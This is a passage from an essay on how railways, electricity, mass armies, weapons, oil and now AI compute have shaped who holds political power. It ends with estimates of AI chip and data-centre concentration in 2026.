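Cermeño and colleagues used official figures for 1868, when the rail network was still incomplete. They compared 170 church districts under 36 inspectors, and counted a district as connected only if it had a station and its inspector also lived in a district with one. Before adjusting for other differences, the share of children in permanent schools was about 17 percentage points higher in connected districts. That gap is large, since the average share was only 35%, and it remained large after they allowed for income, towns, old postal routes, rugged land and distance from Stockholm.

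Richer places might have had both better schools and better transport, but some results count against this explanation. A station made little difference if the inspector had none near home, and lines that the government had planned but not yet built made no clear difference. The train also mattered less where the inspector lived within 30 kilometres and could easily ride over. The evidence on what schools taught is weaker. Once the study allowed for the general effect of having a station, a result as strong as the one for geography and history would turn up by chance about one time in five.

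The figures cover a single year, so nobody can check whether a district improved after its line opened. They are still fairly good evidence that trains helped a national government get its way against parishes. But the trains did this by carrying inspectors, and creating the inspectorate was a political decision. There would be no reason to expect the same change in schools in a country that had the same railway but no inspectors.

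The study also covers only the national government's power over the parishes, not who controlled that government. In 1866 Sweden replaced its parliament of four estates with a two-chamber parliament, which only a minority of men could vote for. By 1921 nearly all adult men and women could vote. Railways made it easier for the government in Stockholm to supervise village schools both before and after the vote was extended, but villagers had far more say over the government afterwards.

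Better transport can raise a government's revenue without leading it to replace local rulers with its own officials. Suppose a province could yield 100 in tax. Local notables collect it and pass on 80, while salaried officials would collect all of it but cost 30, leaving 70. The government will keep the notables. If a railway halves the cost of the officials, they bring in 85, which is more than the notables' 80. But the railway also lets inspectors arrive unannounced and check the notables' books. If these inspections make the notables pass on 90, the government will still keep them, but supervise them more closely.

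### Chicago, Berlin and London

Electricity favoured large systems for a somewhat different reason. It is hard to store, so a supplier needs enough generators for its busiest moment. Suppose factories need 10 megawatts by day and 2 in the evening, while homes need 2 by day and 10 in the evening. Two separate suppliers would need 20 megawatts of generators between them, but a single system would need only 12. Larger turbines also used less coal per unit of electricity, and high-voltage lines let engineers put these turbines well outside the city.

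In *Networks of Power* (1983), Thomas Hughes compared how three big cities responded to these advantages before the First World War. Engineers in all three cities knew about them, and manufacturers sold similar equipment across borders.

Chicago came closest to what the engineers wanted. Samuel Insull, who took over the Chicago Edison company in 1892, bought his competitors and cut prices for tram companies and other customers who would keep his generators running outside the evening peak. By 1907 his company, renamed Commonwealth Edison, supplied nearly the whole city. Insull had been asking for state regulation since 1898. A state commission would limit his prices, but it would also protect his monopoly from competitors and from city politicians who might want to take it over. Illinois set up a commission in 1913.

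Berlin also had one dominant company, an offshoot of the electrical manufacturer AEG, but the city set conditions on it. In return for the right to lay cables under the streets, the company paid the city part of its income and accepted controls on its prices and service. The contract also let the city buy the company out, which it did in 1915. Berlin's electricity supply was thus unified under private and then public ownership, with no great change in the machinery.

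London had the same technical opportunity but mostly rejected it. In the late 1880s the engineer Sebastian de Ferranti built a huge power station at Deptford to supply much of the city from one site, but the authorities restricted the area it could serve. An 1882 act had allowed local councils to buy out private suppliers after 21 years, and Parliament extended that period to 42 years in 1888. Many councils ran their own stations and did not want to lose them. A bill to build large stations for all of London failed in 1905.

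By Hughes's count, Greater London on the eve of the war had 65 electricity suppliers, 70 generating stations and 49 different types of supply system. The systems used ten frequencies and 24 distribution voltages, so a household that moved across a borough boundary might find its appliances no longer worked. The average station had a capacity of about 5 megawatts, roughly the same as the single turbine Insull installed at Fisk Street in 1903.

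Hughes wrote about London largely as an engineer might, treating politics as an obstacle to a better system. He was probably right that a unified system would have been cheaper. But a borough councillor who defended a small municipal station was also defending voters' right to dismiss whoever ran it, and some Londoners may have thought this worth a higher bill. The fragmented system lasted for about forty years, partly because each supplier had customers and equipment tied to its own standard, an effect Hughes called momentum.

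London's chaotic electricity supply did not quickly put Britain at a disadvantage against rival states. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) count Britain among the leaders in applying electricity to war, including naval wireless and searchlights. They argue that armed forces benefited from electricity according to how well they could draw on a strong civilian base of skills, industry and infrastructure. Russia used electronic countermeasures in combat as early as 1904 but fell behind because it lacked such a base. Britain apparently had a strong electrical industry despite the disorder in its capital's supply.

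The gains from electricity also arrived slowly. Ding and Dafoe note that a factory saved little by just replacing its steam engine with an electric motor. Most of the benefit came after owners reorganised the whole plant so that each machine had its own motor. Slow gains give governments time to try different arrangements before anyone can tell which works best.

### Who owned the grid?

Britain eventually gave in to the pressure to connect London's suppliers. In 1926 a Conservative government created the Central Electricity Board to build a national high-voltage grid at a standard 50 cycles a second. North-east England, which had one of the most advanced systems in the country, had to convert from 40. Companies and councils kept their power stations, but the board told selected stations when to run, bought their output and sold it back to local suppliers. This is good evidence for a limited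 kind of determinism, because Britain could put off a unified grid but had to forgo the savings while it did.

The grid did not require any particular kind of owner, however. Parliament had chosen a public board to run the wires and left the power stations with a mix of public and private owners. A Labour government nationalised more than 500 electricity undertakings in 1948, and a Conservative one began selling the industry to private shareholders in 1990. Engineers kept the same frequency and many of the same power lines through both changes.

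In Russia the political change came before most of the electricity. The Bolsheviks seized power in 1917, took over the private suppliers and in 1920 adopted a plan for 30 large regional power stations. Lenin defined communism as Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country. By Ding and Dafoe's calculation, Russia's output of electricity per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. One-party rule was more than a decade old by then, so a national grid can hardly have caused it. But a government that owned the suppliers could build large stations without asking shareholders or councils.

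American ownership became much more concentrated in the 1920s, mainly because holding companies, which own shares in other companies, let investors control large businesses with relatively little money. Suppose a group of electricity suppliers worth $1 billion has raised half its money from bonds and half from voting shares. Whoever owns half of those shares, worth $250 million, can control the group. If a holding company buys them and raises its own money in the same way, an investor can control the holding company, and so the suppliers, with $62.5 million. Each further holding company added on top divides the amount needed by four. With three holding companies, about $4 million controls $1 billion of power stations and lines.

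By 1932 the eight largest holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned electricity business in the United States. Some of their power stations benefited from being connected to one another, but many groups owned suppliers in distant states that shared no wires. Insull's pyramid collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small investors. A law of 1935 then banned the tallest pyramids and confined most groups to a single connected system. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. The law lasted seventy years, until Congress repealed it in 2005, and kept ownership less concentrated than the financiers wanted without making anyone give up large turbines or long transmission lines.

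Control of electricity took another form in the American countryside, where farmers formed cooperatives to supply it. In the mid-1930s about nine in ten town and city homes had electricity, compared with little more than one in ten farms. Private suppliers thought most farms were too far apart to be worth connecting. From 1935 a new federal agency, the Rural Electrification Administration, lent the cooperatives money at low interest. Each cooperative member had one vote, however much electricity they used. The agency's engineers also simplified the design of rural lines, which cut the cost per mile from roughly $1,500 or more to under $1,000.

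About a third of farms had electricity by 1940 and around nine in ten by the early 1950s. Cooperatives were only partly responsible for this growth, because farm incomes rose during the war and private companies hurried to connect the best customers before a cooperative could. But the cooperatives showed that dispersed owners could run part of a technology with large economies of scale. Many controlled only the local wires and bought their power from large stations owned by others. Public bodies and cooperatives eventually took over electricity supply throughout Nebraska, while private companies continued to supply most of neighbouring Iowa.

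| Supplier | Owner | Who could replace the managers |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Edison, Chicago, 1920s | Private shareholders, under state price regulation | The shareholders |
| Berlin's electricity company, 1920s | The city | The city government |
| A London borough's electricity department, 1920s | The borough | Councillors, whom local voters elected |
| Britain's national grid, 1930s | A public board | The transport minister, who appointed the board |
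| A Soviet regional power station, 1930s | The state | The government and the Communist Party |
| An American rural cooperative, late 1930s | Its customers | The customers, with one vote each |

All six used alternating current and similar turbines, or bought power from someone who did. Some technical differences persisted. Eastern Japan still runs on 50 hertz and western Japan on 60, because early companies in Tokyo bought German generators and those in Osaka bought American ones. Spain and Russia kept railway tracks wider than those of most of Europe. Still, engineers had strong reasons to make machines compatible wherever networks met, but no comparable reason to make the owners alike, since cooperatives and private companies can feed power into the same line.

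The right to vote managers out could also give owners little control. Turnout in cooperative elections is often very low, and small shareholders in Insull's companies had almost no influence. Managers who understood the system had an advantage over owners who did not, whether those owners were farmers or ministers. Chandler's hierarchy therefore moved some power to a new class of experts nearly everywhere, and this may be the best argument that railways and electricity put the same kind of people in charge. But these experts mostly controlled timetables, investment and staff, and owners and governments could still overrule them.

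### Running a network and ruling a state

The people who controlled a network sometimes had great influence outside it. In November 1883 American railway managers introduced standard time zones, and most cities reset their clocks to match, although Congress did not put the zones into law until 1918. The Southern Pacific Railroad had such a hold on California's politicians that critics called it the Octopus. In 1926 Insull gave more than $100,000 to the Senate campaign of Frank Smith, who chaired the Illinois commission that regulated Insull's companies.

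But the companies needed the support of legislatures and courts that they did not own, and they could lose it. Californians elected Hiram Johnson as governor in 1910 on a promise to get the Southern Pacific out of politics. The next year he strengthened the state's railway commission, and voters gained the power to propose laws and remove officials before their terms ended. Smith won his election in Illinois, but the Senate refused to seat him. In both cases people outside the network had an independent way to act against those who ran it. If the railway had also controlled the vote count or the police, Johnson's campaign might have failed.

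A country's government could change completely while its railways and power grid stayed much the same. Germany had an emperor until 1918, then a republic, and from 1933 a dictatorship, but its trains and power stations kept much the same equipment and many of the same engineers. After the Second World War, the political division of Berlin split the city's power grid despite the technical advantages of keeping it connected. East Germany cut West Berlin off from the surrounding grid in 1952, and West Berlin had to generate all its own electricity until engineers reconnected it in December 1994, five years after the Wall opened.

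## When have rulers needed the cooperation of many people?

Railways allowed governments to move and feed armies of millions, though they didn't determine who would govern Germany or Sweden. A ruler who needs millions of soldiers, and the taxes to equip them, has to care what millions of people will tolerate, while one who can stay safe with a few thousand well-armed guards has much less reason to. This is the strongest historical link from technology to political power because it depends only on technology changing how many soldiers, workers and taxpayers a ruler needs, and not on any machine requiring a hierarchy.

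Rulers' need for people's cooperation helps those people only if they can refuse together. A conscript who refuses alone goes to prison, but when the Petrograd garrison refused to keep shooting at crowds in March 1917, the tsar abdicated within days.

### Cheap and expensive weapons

Two months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, the novelist George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. Rifles were easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and Tibetans could fight for their independence. Only three or four countries could build an atom bomb, so Orwell expected two or three super-states to divide the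 world, leaving the peoples they ruled with even less hope.

The idea is much older than Orwell. Hariri and Wingender (2025) point out in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* that Aristotle linked cavalry to oligarchy, infantry to moderate democracy and war galleys to radical democracy. Few Greeks could afford a horse, but Athens needed thousands of poor citizens to row its ships.

Orwell argued that expensive weapons tend to favor despotism and that cheap, simple ones give common people a chance. He allowed for exceptions, but there are many. The soldiers of Louis XIV and Frederick the Great carried muskets, as did the American revolutionaries, and England's longbowmen lived under kings. After 1945 the most powerful weapons became far more expensive, yet most European colonies in Asia and Africa won independence within thirty years, and the world had several times as many democracies in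 2000 as in 1945.

A weapon's price is a poor guide to how many people a ruler needs. A bomber fleet costs so much partly because many people have to build, fuel and pay for it. The American atom bomb project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. But cheap weapons could favour a despot if a handful of loyal operators could control thousands of them. The number of people who must cooperate to produce a given amount of force seems a better measure than price.

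### The winning coalition

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow defined more exactly whom a ruler needs. The selectorate is everyone with some formal say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the smallest group within it whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. That coalition may include nearly half the voters in a democracy but only a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

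The size of a ruler's coalition affects how the ruler spends money. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on keeping supporters happy. That is $1 million each for a coalition of 1,000 people, but only $200 each for a coalition of 5 million. The ruler would probably please the larger coalition more with roads, schools and honest courts, which also benefit everyone else.

The share of possible supporters a ruler needs also affects loyalty. If a ruler picks 1,000 supporters from 100,000 possible ones, a supporter who helps a challenger into office has roughly a 1% chance of a place in the next coalition. This gives supporters good reason to stay loyal, even if the ruler keeps much of the money. Defecting would be far less risky if the coalition included half of the possible supporters.

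On this theory, a technology matters if it changes the size of the ruler's coalition. But a ruler can need people who are not in the coalition. Stalin needed millions of conscripts, yet he kept power by controlling far fewer party, army and police officials. Replacing the conscripts with machines would have changed his coalition only if the conscripts, or officers speaking for them, had been able to bargain with him.

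The evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors reported that governments with larger coalitions provide more public goods, but coalition size is hard to measure separately from democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone showed in 2008 that many of the statistical results disappear after a more standard adjustment for democracy. The theory is still useful for working out whom a ruler needs, but the evidence is too weak to use it to predict how much a smaller coalition would harm everyone else.

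### When would a revolt pay?

People outside the coalition may still be able to overthrow it. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson worked out when this threat is credible. In their simplest model, a rich elite rules over a larger number of poorer citizens. The elite receives a share θ of income, and a revolt would destroy a share μ of output.

If total income is Y, the citizens have (1 − θ)Y between them without a revolt. After a successful revolt they take everything that remains, which is (1 − μ)Y. They gain from revolting if (1 − μ)Y is greater than (1 − θ)Y, which simplifies to:

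θ > μ

The example below uses invented numbers, with total income set at 100. In it, automation can raise the elite's share, because income that used to go to workers goes to the owners of machines, and it can make revolt more destructive, because the regime has automated its repression.

| | θ | μ | Citizens' income without a revolt | Citizens' income after a revolt | Is the threat credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
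| Before automation | 0.60 | 0.40 | 40 | 60 | Yes |
| Only the elite's share rises | 0.75 | 0.40 | 25 | 60 | Yes, more than before |
| Only the cost of revolt rises | 0.60 | 0.80 | 40 | 20 | No |
| Both rise | 0.75 | 0.80 | 25 | 20 | No |

If automation only made the elite richer, the citizens would gain 35 from a revolt instead of 20, so the elite would have more to fear. If both shares rose, the citizens would be much poorer than before but couldn't credibly threaten to revolt. Faster growth wouldn't change this, because the condition depends only on the shares. If total income in the last row doubled to 200, the citizens would have 50 if they accepted the regime and 40 if they revolted.

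A frightened elite could offer money instead of the vote, but citizens may not believe that the payments will last. In 1381 English peasants marched on London, seized the Tower and got Richard II to agree to abolish serfdom. Once they had gone home, he broke his promises, saying he had made them under threat, and the authorities executed many of the revolt's leaders. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites extend the vote because it is harder to take back than a promise. With the vote, citizens who can organise only briefly, during a war or an economic crisis, keep some power afterwards.

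The elite can also use force. In a fuller version of the model, repression costs the elite a fraction κ of its income. Suppose the elite has an income of 60 and expects a democratic government to tax away 15, or a quarter. If lesser concessions won't satisfy the citizens, the elite will give them the vote when κ is above a quarter and repress them when it is below. Cheaper repression can therefore prevent democracy even if citizens would still gain from a revolt. In a very unequal society, the elite has more to lose from democracy and so more reason to use force. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect democratisation at moderate levels of inequality, where citizens have something to gain from revolt and elites would lose little enough from democracy to accept it.

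My table therefore simplifies repression by treating it as a rise in μ. This treatment fits best where surveillance stops people from organising, because Acemoglu and Robinson use μ partly to represent the difficulty of acting together.

That difficulty is also the model's main weakness. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, objects that the condition θ > μ only establishes whether citizens would gain as a group. Someone who stays at home during a successful revolt gets the same new government without the risk of being shot, so everybody has a reason to leave the fighting to others. Acemoglu and Robinson discuss ways around this, such as giving land to peasants who cooperate, as Vietnamese communists did, but for most of the book they assume that the citizens have solved the problem. Apolte seems right that θ > μ can't be a sufficient condition for revolt. He also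 doubts that it is necessary, because a small group, whose leaders need not be poor, can seize power for its own benefit.

The basic model also assumes that the elite can buy repression and that it always works. In Romania in December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered the army to put down demonstrations, but the army changed sides. One of the main reasons rulers have needed wide support is that soldiers might refuse orders, and AI could remove that reason by replacing them. The formula also leaves out strikes, which let workers stop production without seizing anything.

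### Railways and the mass army

The best evidence that technology changes how many people a state needs comes from *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012; journal version 2014). The paper analyses the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, using 443 cases, each covering one country in one year of war. The average wartime army had about 180,000 soldiers in the eighteenth century, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. As a share of the population, it stayed below 2% for three centuries and then doubled to 3.4%.

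Onorato and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to railways. Before railways, an army's food had to come by wagon or from the surrounding farms, and an army of a million would soon have starved. In 1859 France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war. Great powers' wartime armies were on average about 2 million larger after that year than before, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. There was no clear jump after 1789, although historians often credit the French Revolution with inventing the nation in arms. After 1970, when guided missiles were becoming practical, armies shrank by about 1.2 million.

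A change at a particular date could have many causes, so Onorato and colleagues also examined how army size varied with the length of each country's railways. An extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. Once they allowed for track and missiles, the estimated jump in 1859 fell from 2 million soldiers to about 220,000, too small to distinguish from zero. They also cite evidence that states expecting war tended to nationalise their railways and then build less track, which makes it less likely that governments built railways because they wanted large armies.

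The result for missiles is less certain because great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the countries with cruise missiles were also acquiring nuclear weapons and other ways to strike from a distance. Even the railway result is less secure for the share of people under arms than for the size of armies, because the effect on the share disappears when the comparison accounts for whatever affected all countries in a given year. Still, the study makes a good case that railways let states use millions of soldiers and that later weapons reduced the need for them.

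### Did soldiers get the vote?

Britain is the most persuasive example of soldiers gaining political rights. About 40% of British men could not vote before the First World War, and politicians found it hard to justify excluding them once they were in the trenches. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30, which raised the electorate from about 8 million to 21 million. Parliament also let men who had served vote at 19 and barred conscientious objectors from voting for five years, so military service evidently influenced its decision.

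But Parliament did not give the vote to most of the young women who had worked in munitions factories. Norway gave all women the vote in 1913 and Denmark in 1915, and neither country fought in the First World War. France called up about 8 million men but did not give women the vote until 1944. More than 350,000 black Americans served in the war, yet southern states kept most black citizens from voting until the 1960s. Mass war seems to have sped up reform where campaigners were already strong, without being necessary or sufficient for it.

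The evidence on taxation is more consistent. *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, found that countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased taxes on the highest incomes much more than countries that did not. The top American income tax rate went from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage argue that because the state was conscripting poor men to fight, people thought it fair to make the rich pay more. Governments at war also badly needed revenue, but that alone doesn't explain why so much of it came from the rich.

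If mass armies reliably produced democracy, universal conscription should have been dangerous for autocrats, and some of them thought it was. In *The Imperial Republic and Pax-Americana*, Timcke quotes the political scientist Carles Boix on the Austrian statesman Metternich, who wanted the powers that had defeated Napoleon to agree to abolish conscription. Russia and Austria kept conscripting some of their subjects but made conscription universal only after military defeats, Russia after the Crimean War and Austria after losing to Prussia. Dafoe's argument about military competition would predict this.

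Yet autocrats who adopted universal conscription often kept power for a long time. Onorato and colleagues date universal conscription to 1813 in Prussia, 1868 in Austria, 1873 in Japan and 1874 in Russia, well before Britain in 1916 and the United States in 1917. From 1849 to 1918, Prussia weighted votes for its own parliament by how much tax each voter paid. All German men could vote for the national parliament from 1871, but that parliament could not choose the chancellor. Japan gave all men the vote in 1925, 52 years after it began conscripting them. Communist China introduced universal conscription in 1953 and has never held a contested national election.

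Rulers could also keep conscripts loyal without giving them political power. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that elites who needed mass armies provided more public goods, took less for themselves and tried to give the population a common national identity. Because the ruler needed him, a peasant's son might get schooling and be better off than his grandfather, but he would have no say in who governed him, and the same people would hold power.

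Conscripts had the most power when a war was going badly. Russia's soldiers helped to end the monarchy in 1917, and in 1918 a mutiny of German sailors set off the revolution that ended Prussia's unequal franchise. By then, Russia had had universal conscription for more than forty years and Prussia for a century. Conscription armed large numbers of men and brought them together, but they turned against their rulers only when a war was going disastrously.

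Citizens of established democracies have so far kept the vote even when their governments stopped needing them as soldiers. Timcke argues that the way the American state fights wars frees it from bargaining with its population, because ordinary people have little that it needs. But the United States ended the draft in 1973, and Americans have voted in every election since. This suggests that rights can outlast the military need that helped create them, though the government still depended on Americans to work and pay taxes.

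### Imported weapons

Autocracies that never granted those rights are a harder test, because modern weapons may have made it easier for them to refuse. In *The Perils of Modern Arms*, the political scientist Jacob Hariri and the economist Asger Wingender argue that Western Europe was unusual because its weapons and its civilian economy advanced together, so citizens became richer and better organised at about the same rate as governments became better armed. Elsewhere, governments could import weapons only a few decades out of date, even if their economies were a century or more behind.

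*Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) records when every independent country between 1820 and 2010 adopted each of 29 types of weapon, from flintlock muskets to combat helicopters. At the same income per person, autocracies with better weapons than the median autocracy were half as likely to become democracies. The yearly chance of democratisation is about 1.3 percentage points lower in the best-armed autocracies than in the worst-armed, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*.

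A difference of that size adds up over time. Suppose an autocracy with old weapons has a 2.6% chance of becoming a democracy each year (an invented figure) and one with modern weapons has half that, 1.3%. Over thirty years, the first has about a 55% chance of democratising at least once and the second about 32%. Modern weapons would make democratisation much less likely, but about a third of well-armed autocracies would still democratise.

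Hariri and Wingender also have evidence of how this happens. Popular uprisings contributed to about two-thirds of democratisations in their period, but an uprising made democratisation significantly more likely only in countries where weapons were not ahead of the economy. They later note that, for the same military budget, better-armed states keep smaller armies. The ruler of such a state needs fewer soldiers to put down a protest and has fewer who might join it.

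Rulers who expect trouble may buy more weapons, which would make weapons look more harmful to democracy than they are. To deal with this, Hariri and Wingender predicted each country's arsenal from other countries' arsenals, giving nearby countries more weight. Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, reran the analysis. The main results held when they gave newer weapons more weight and when they left out any single country, decade or region. But one of their tests suggested that the predicted arsenals were also related to income, trade and war, any of which could itself affect democracy. They cautioned that limited computing power had restricted this test.

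The study is therefore fairly good evidence that weapons help existing autocrats. It doesn't show that weapons turn democracies into autocracies, and many of the best-armed countries have been democracies throughout. The same helicopter could greatly affect who rules in one country and barely affect it in another, depending on who was in charge when it arrived.

### Rulers who don't need taxpayers

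Oil revenue can reduce a ruler's need for taxpayers, just as modern weapons reduce the need for soldiers. Kuwait's ruling family once relied on money from the town's merchants, who used this leverage in 1938 to set up an elected council, though it lasted only months. In *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990), Jill Crystal describes how the ruler stopped needing the merchants' money after oil exports began in 1946, and how the merchants largely gave up their claim to a say in government in return for a share of the new wealth.

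People in the Gulf monarchies still pay no personal income tax, and foreigners do most of the work in private companies. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, whom the government can deport. The rulers hardly need their citizens' taxes or labour, yet they have treated them generously, giving them free health care and often comfortable government jobs. But these citizens have far less political power than Norwegians, and the foreign workers have even less.

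When drillers found oil in Norwegian waters in 1969, Norway had had a parliament since 1814 and votes for all adults since 1913. Parliament chose to put the government's oil income into a fund and to spend only about 3% of the fund in a typical year. Norwegians still pay high taxes, which cover most public spending. The government could have cut those taxes and depended less on them, but voters and their representatives decided against it.

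Evidence from two countries or regions can't settle whether oil harms democracy, and political scientists still disagree about it. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, both inside and outside the Middle East. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that such countries may have been undemocratic for other reasons, such as a weak state that never developed other industries. They followed countries over much longer periods, before and after the countries came to rely on oil, and found no sign that oil made them more authoritarian and, if anything, that it made them less so.

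Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in poorer countries and kept much of the profit. During the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry and began to receive the money themselves. This explanation fits both sets of results quite well, and it implies that oil's effect on democracy depended on who owned the oil.

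Oil may even help democracy in some places. Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that when oil pays for public spending, the rich have less reason to fear that voters will tax them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, democracy then costs the elite less, so they are less tempted to use repression. Dunning thought this had happened in Venezuela, where elected governments alternated peacefully for forty years from 1958. The effect evidently didn't last, since Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro then used oil money to help dismantle most of the limits on the presidency.

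Early institutions probably explain much of the difference between Norway and the Gulf, but Norway was also richer, better educated and surrounded by democracies. Botswana had none of these advantages. It held its first general election in 1965 and became independent in 1966, a year before prospectors found the diamonds that later provided much of the government's revenue. It has held regular elections ever since, and when the governing party finally lost one in 2024, it handed over power. This suggests that even fairly new institutions can survive sudden wealth if they are in place before it arrives.

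Kuwait has had a much stronger parliament than the United Arab Emirates, although both are rich in oil. In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), Michael Herb traces the difference to 1961, when Iraq claimed Kuwait just as British protection ended. The emir wanted public support, so he agreed to a constitution with an elected parliament. Apart from two long interruptions, the parliament questioned ministers and blocked laws for decades after the threat had eased. In May 2024, a later emir suspended it for up to four years. He could keep paying public salaries without taxes approved by parliament.

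## Which features of today's AI concentrate control, and which spread it?

Oil freed Gulf rulers from depending on taxpayers only once the rulers received the money. Similarly, AI that could do the work of soldiers and taxpayers would free a ruler from depending on them only if the ruler controlled it and they had nothing as good. So it matters who can build the strongest models, who can run them, and how long everyone else has to wait for models as strong. In late 2026, some features of AI concentrate control in a few companies in two countries, while others spread it widely. Most of these features depend on cost, which changes every year, or on policy, which a government or company can change in a week.

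### The cost of staying at the frontier

More computing power has so far produced more capable models, so the leading companies keep buying it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic Commits $895BN. Quarterly Revenue* (2026) reports from the company's stock market filing that it has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

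Universities, trade unions and small countries cannot afford these sums, but some governments can. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, which is less than Britain spends on defence. Building the most advanced models is expensive partly because several companies are trying to outspend one another, and the same capability costs far less a year later.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest American AI developers were using at the end of 2025. It measures compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

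| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The largest of the five had only about 28% of their combined total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Anthropic rents from SpaceX too, so some of its suppliers are also its competitors.

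Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This implies that Amazon, Google and Microsoft together own somewhat less than the two-thirds that Stead and Hobbs give them. Epoch AI also finds that Google owned the most, largely because it designs its own chips. Google also builds frontier models, so it comes closer than OpenAI or Anthropic to controlling everything it needs.

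The separation between owners and users limits the developers' power, though perhaps only temporarily. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, but Epoch AI expects that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years. They will need outside money to do so, since Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts the cost of their plans at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits. Investors and cloud companies can therefore still refuse them, as Kuwait's merchants could once refuse the emir, but those who can refuse are a far smaller group than a country's taxpayers.

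### Chips

Nvidia's lead in AI chips depends partly on TSMC's factories. A chip can do more calculations if its transistors are packed more densely, but very few factories can manage the highest densities because it is physically difficult. Governments decide who may buy the chips and the machines that make them.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Huawei's best chip is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's, so Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power in total. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030. American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China, and they doubt that Chinese firms will have their own before 2030.

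Memory is another obstacle, because AI chips need a special kind of fast memory and China makes little of it. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

However, a single decision in Washington could change this a great deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Smuggling has had a smaller effect. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia, which is about half the cost of one large Chinese data centre.

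About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. A government in Brazil or Nigeria that wants to run AI on a large scale will probably have to accept terms set by someone else.

### Large data centres and separate sites

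Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images and used the heat they could remove to estimate the site's compute at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre, has about 14 times as much compute. At the same price per unit of compute, a site that size would cost about $90 billion.

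Developers build on this scale because the chips that train a model constantly exchange results, and long or slow connections leave them idle. A rough example uses invented but plausible numbers. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 16 trillion bits, so two distant sites with a link of one trillion bits a second would need 16 seconds to exchange a full copy. If they do this after every 10-second training step, their chips will be idle more than 60% of the time. Exchanging copies only every 500 steps would reduce that to about 0.3%.

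The second arrangement works only if the model still learns properly. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a method called DiLoCo achieved this for small language models with 500 times less communication than usual. China has since tried to link computing sites over long distances. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by the data centre contractor Introl, describes a network of 40 cities that opened in December 2025 and supposedly reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single site. No frontier developer is known to have trained its best model that way, so the figure may not hold for the most demanding work. Still, single giant sites seem to be convenient rather than physically necessary.

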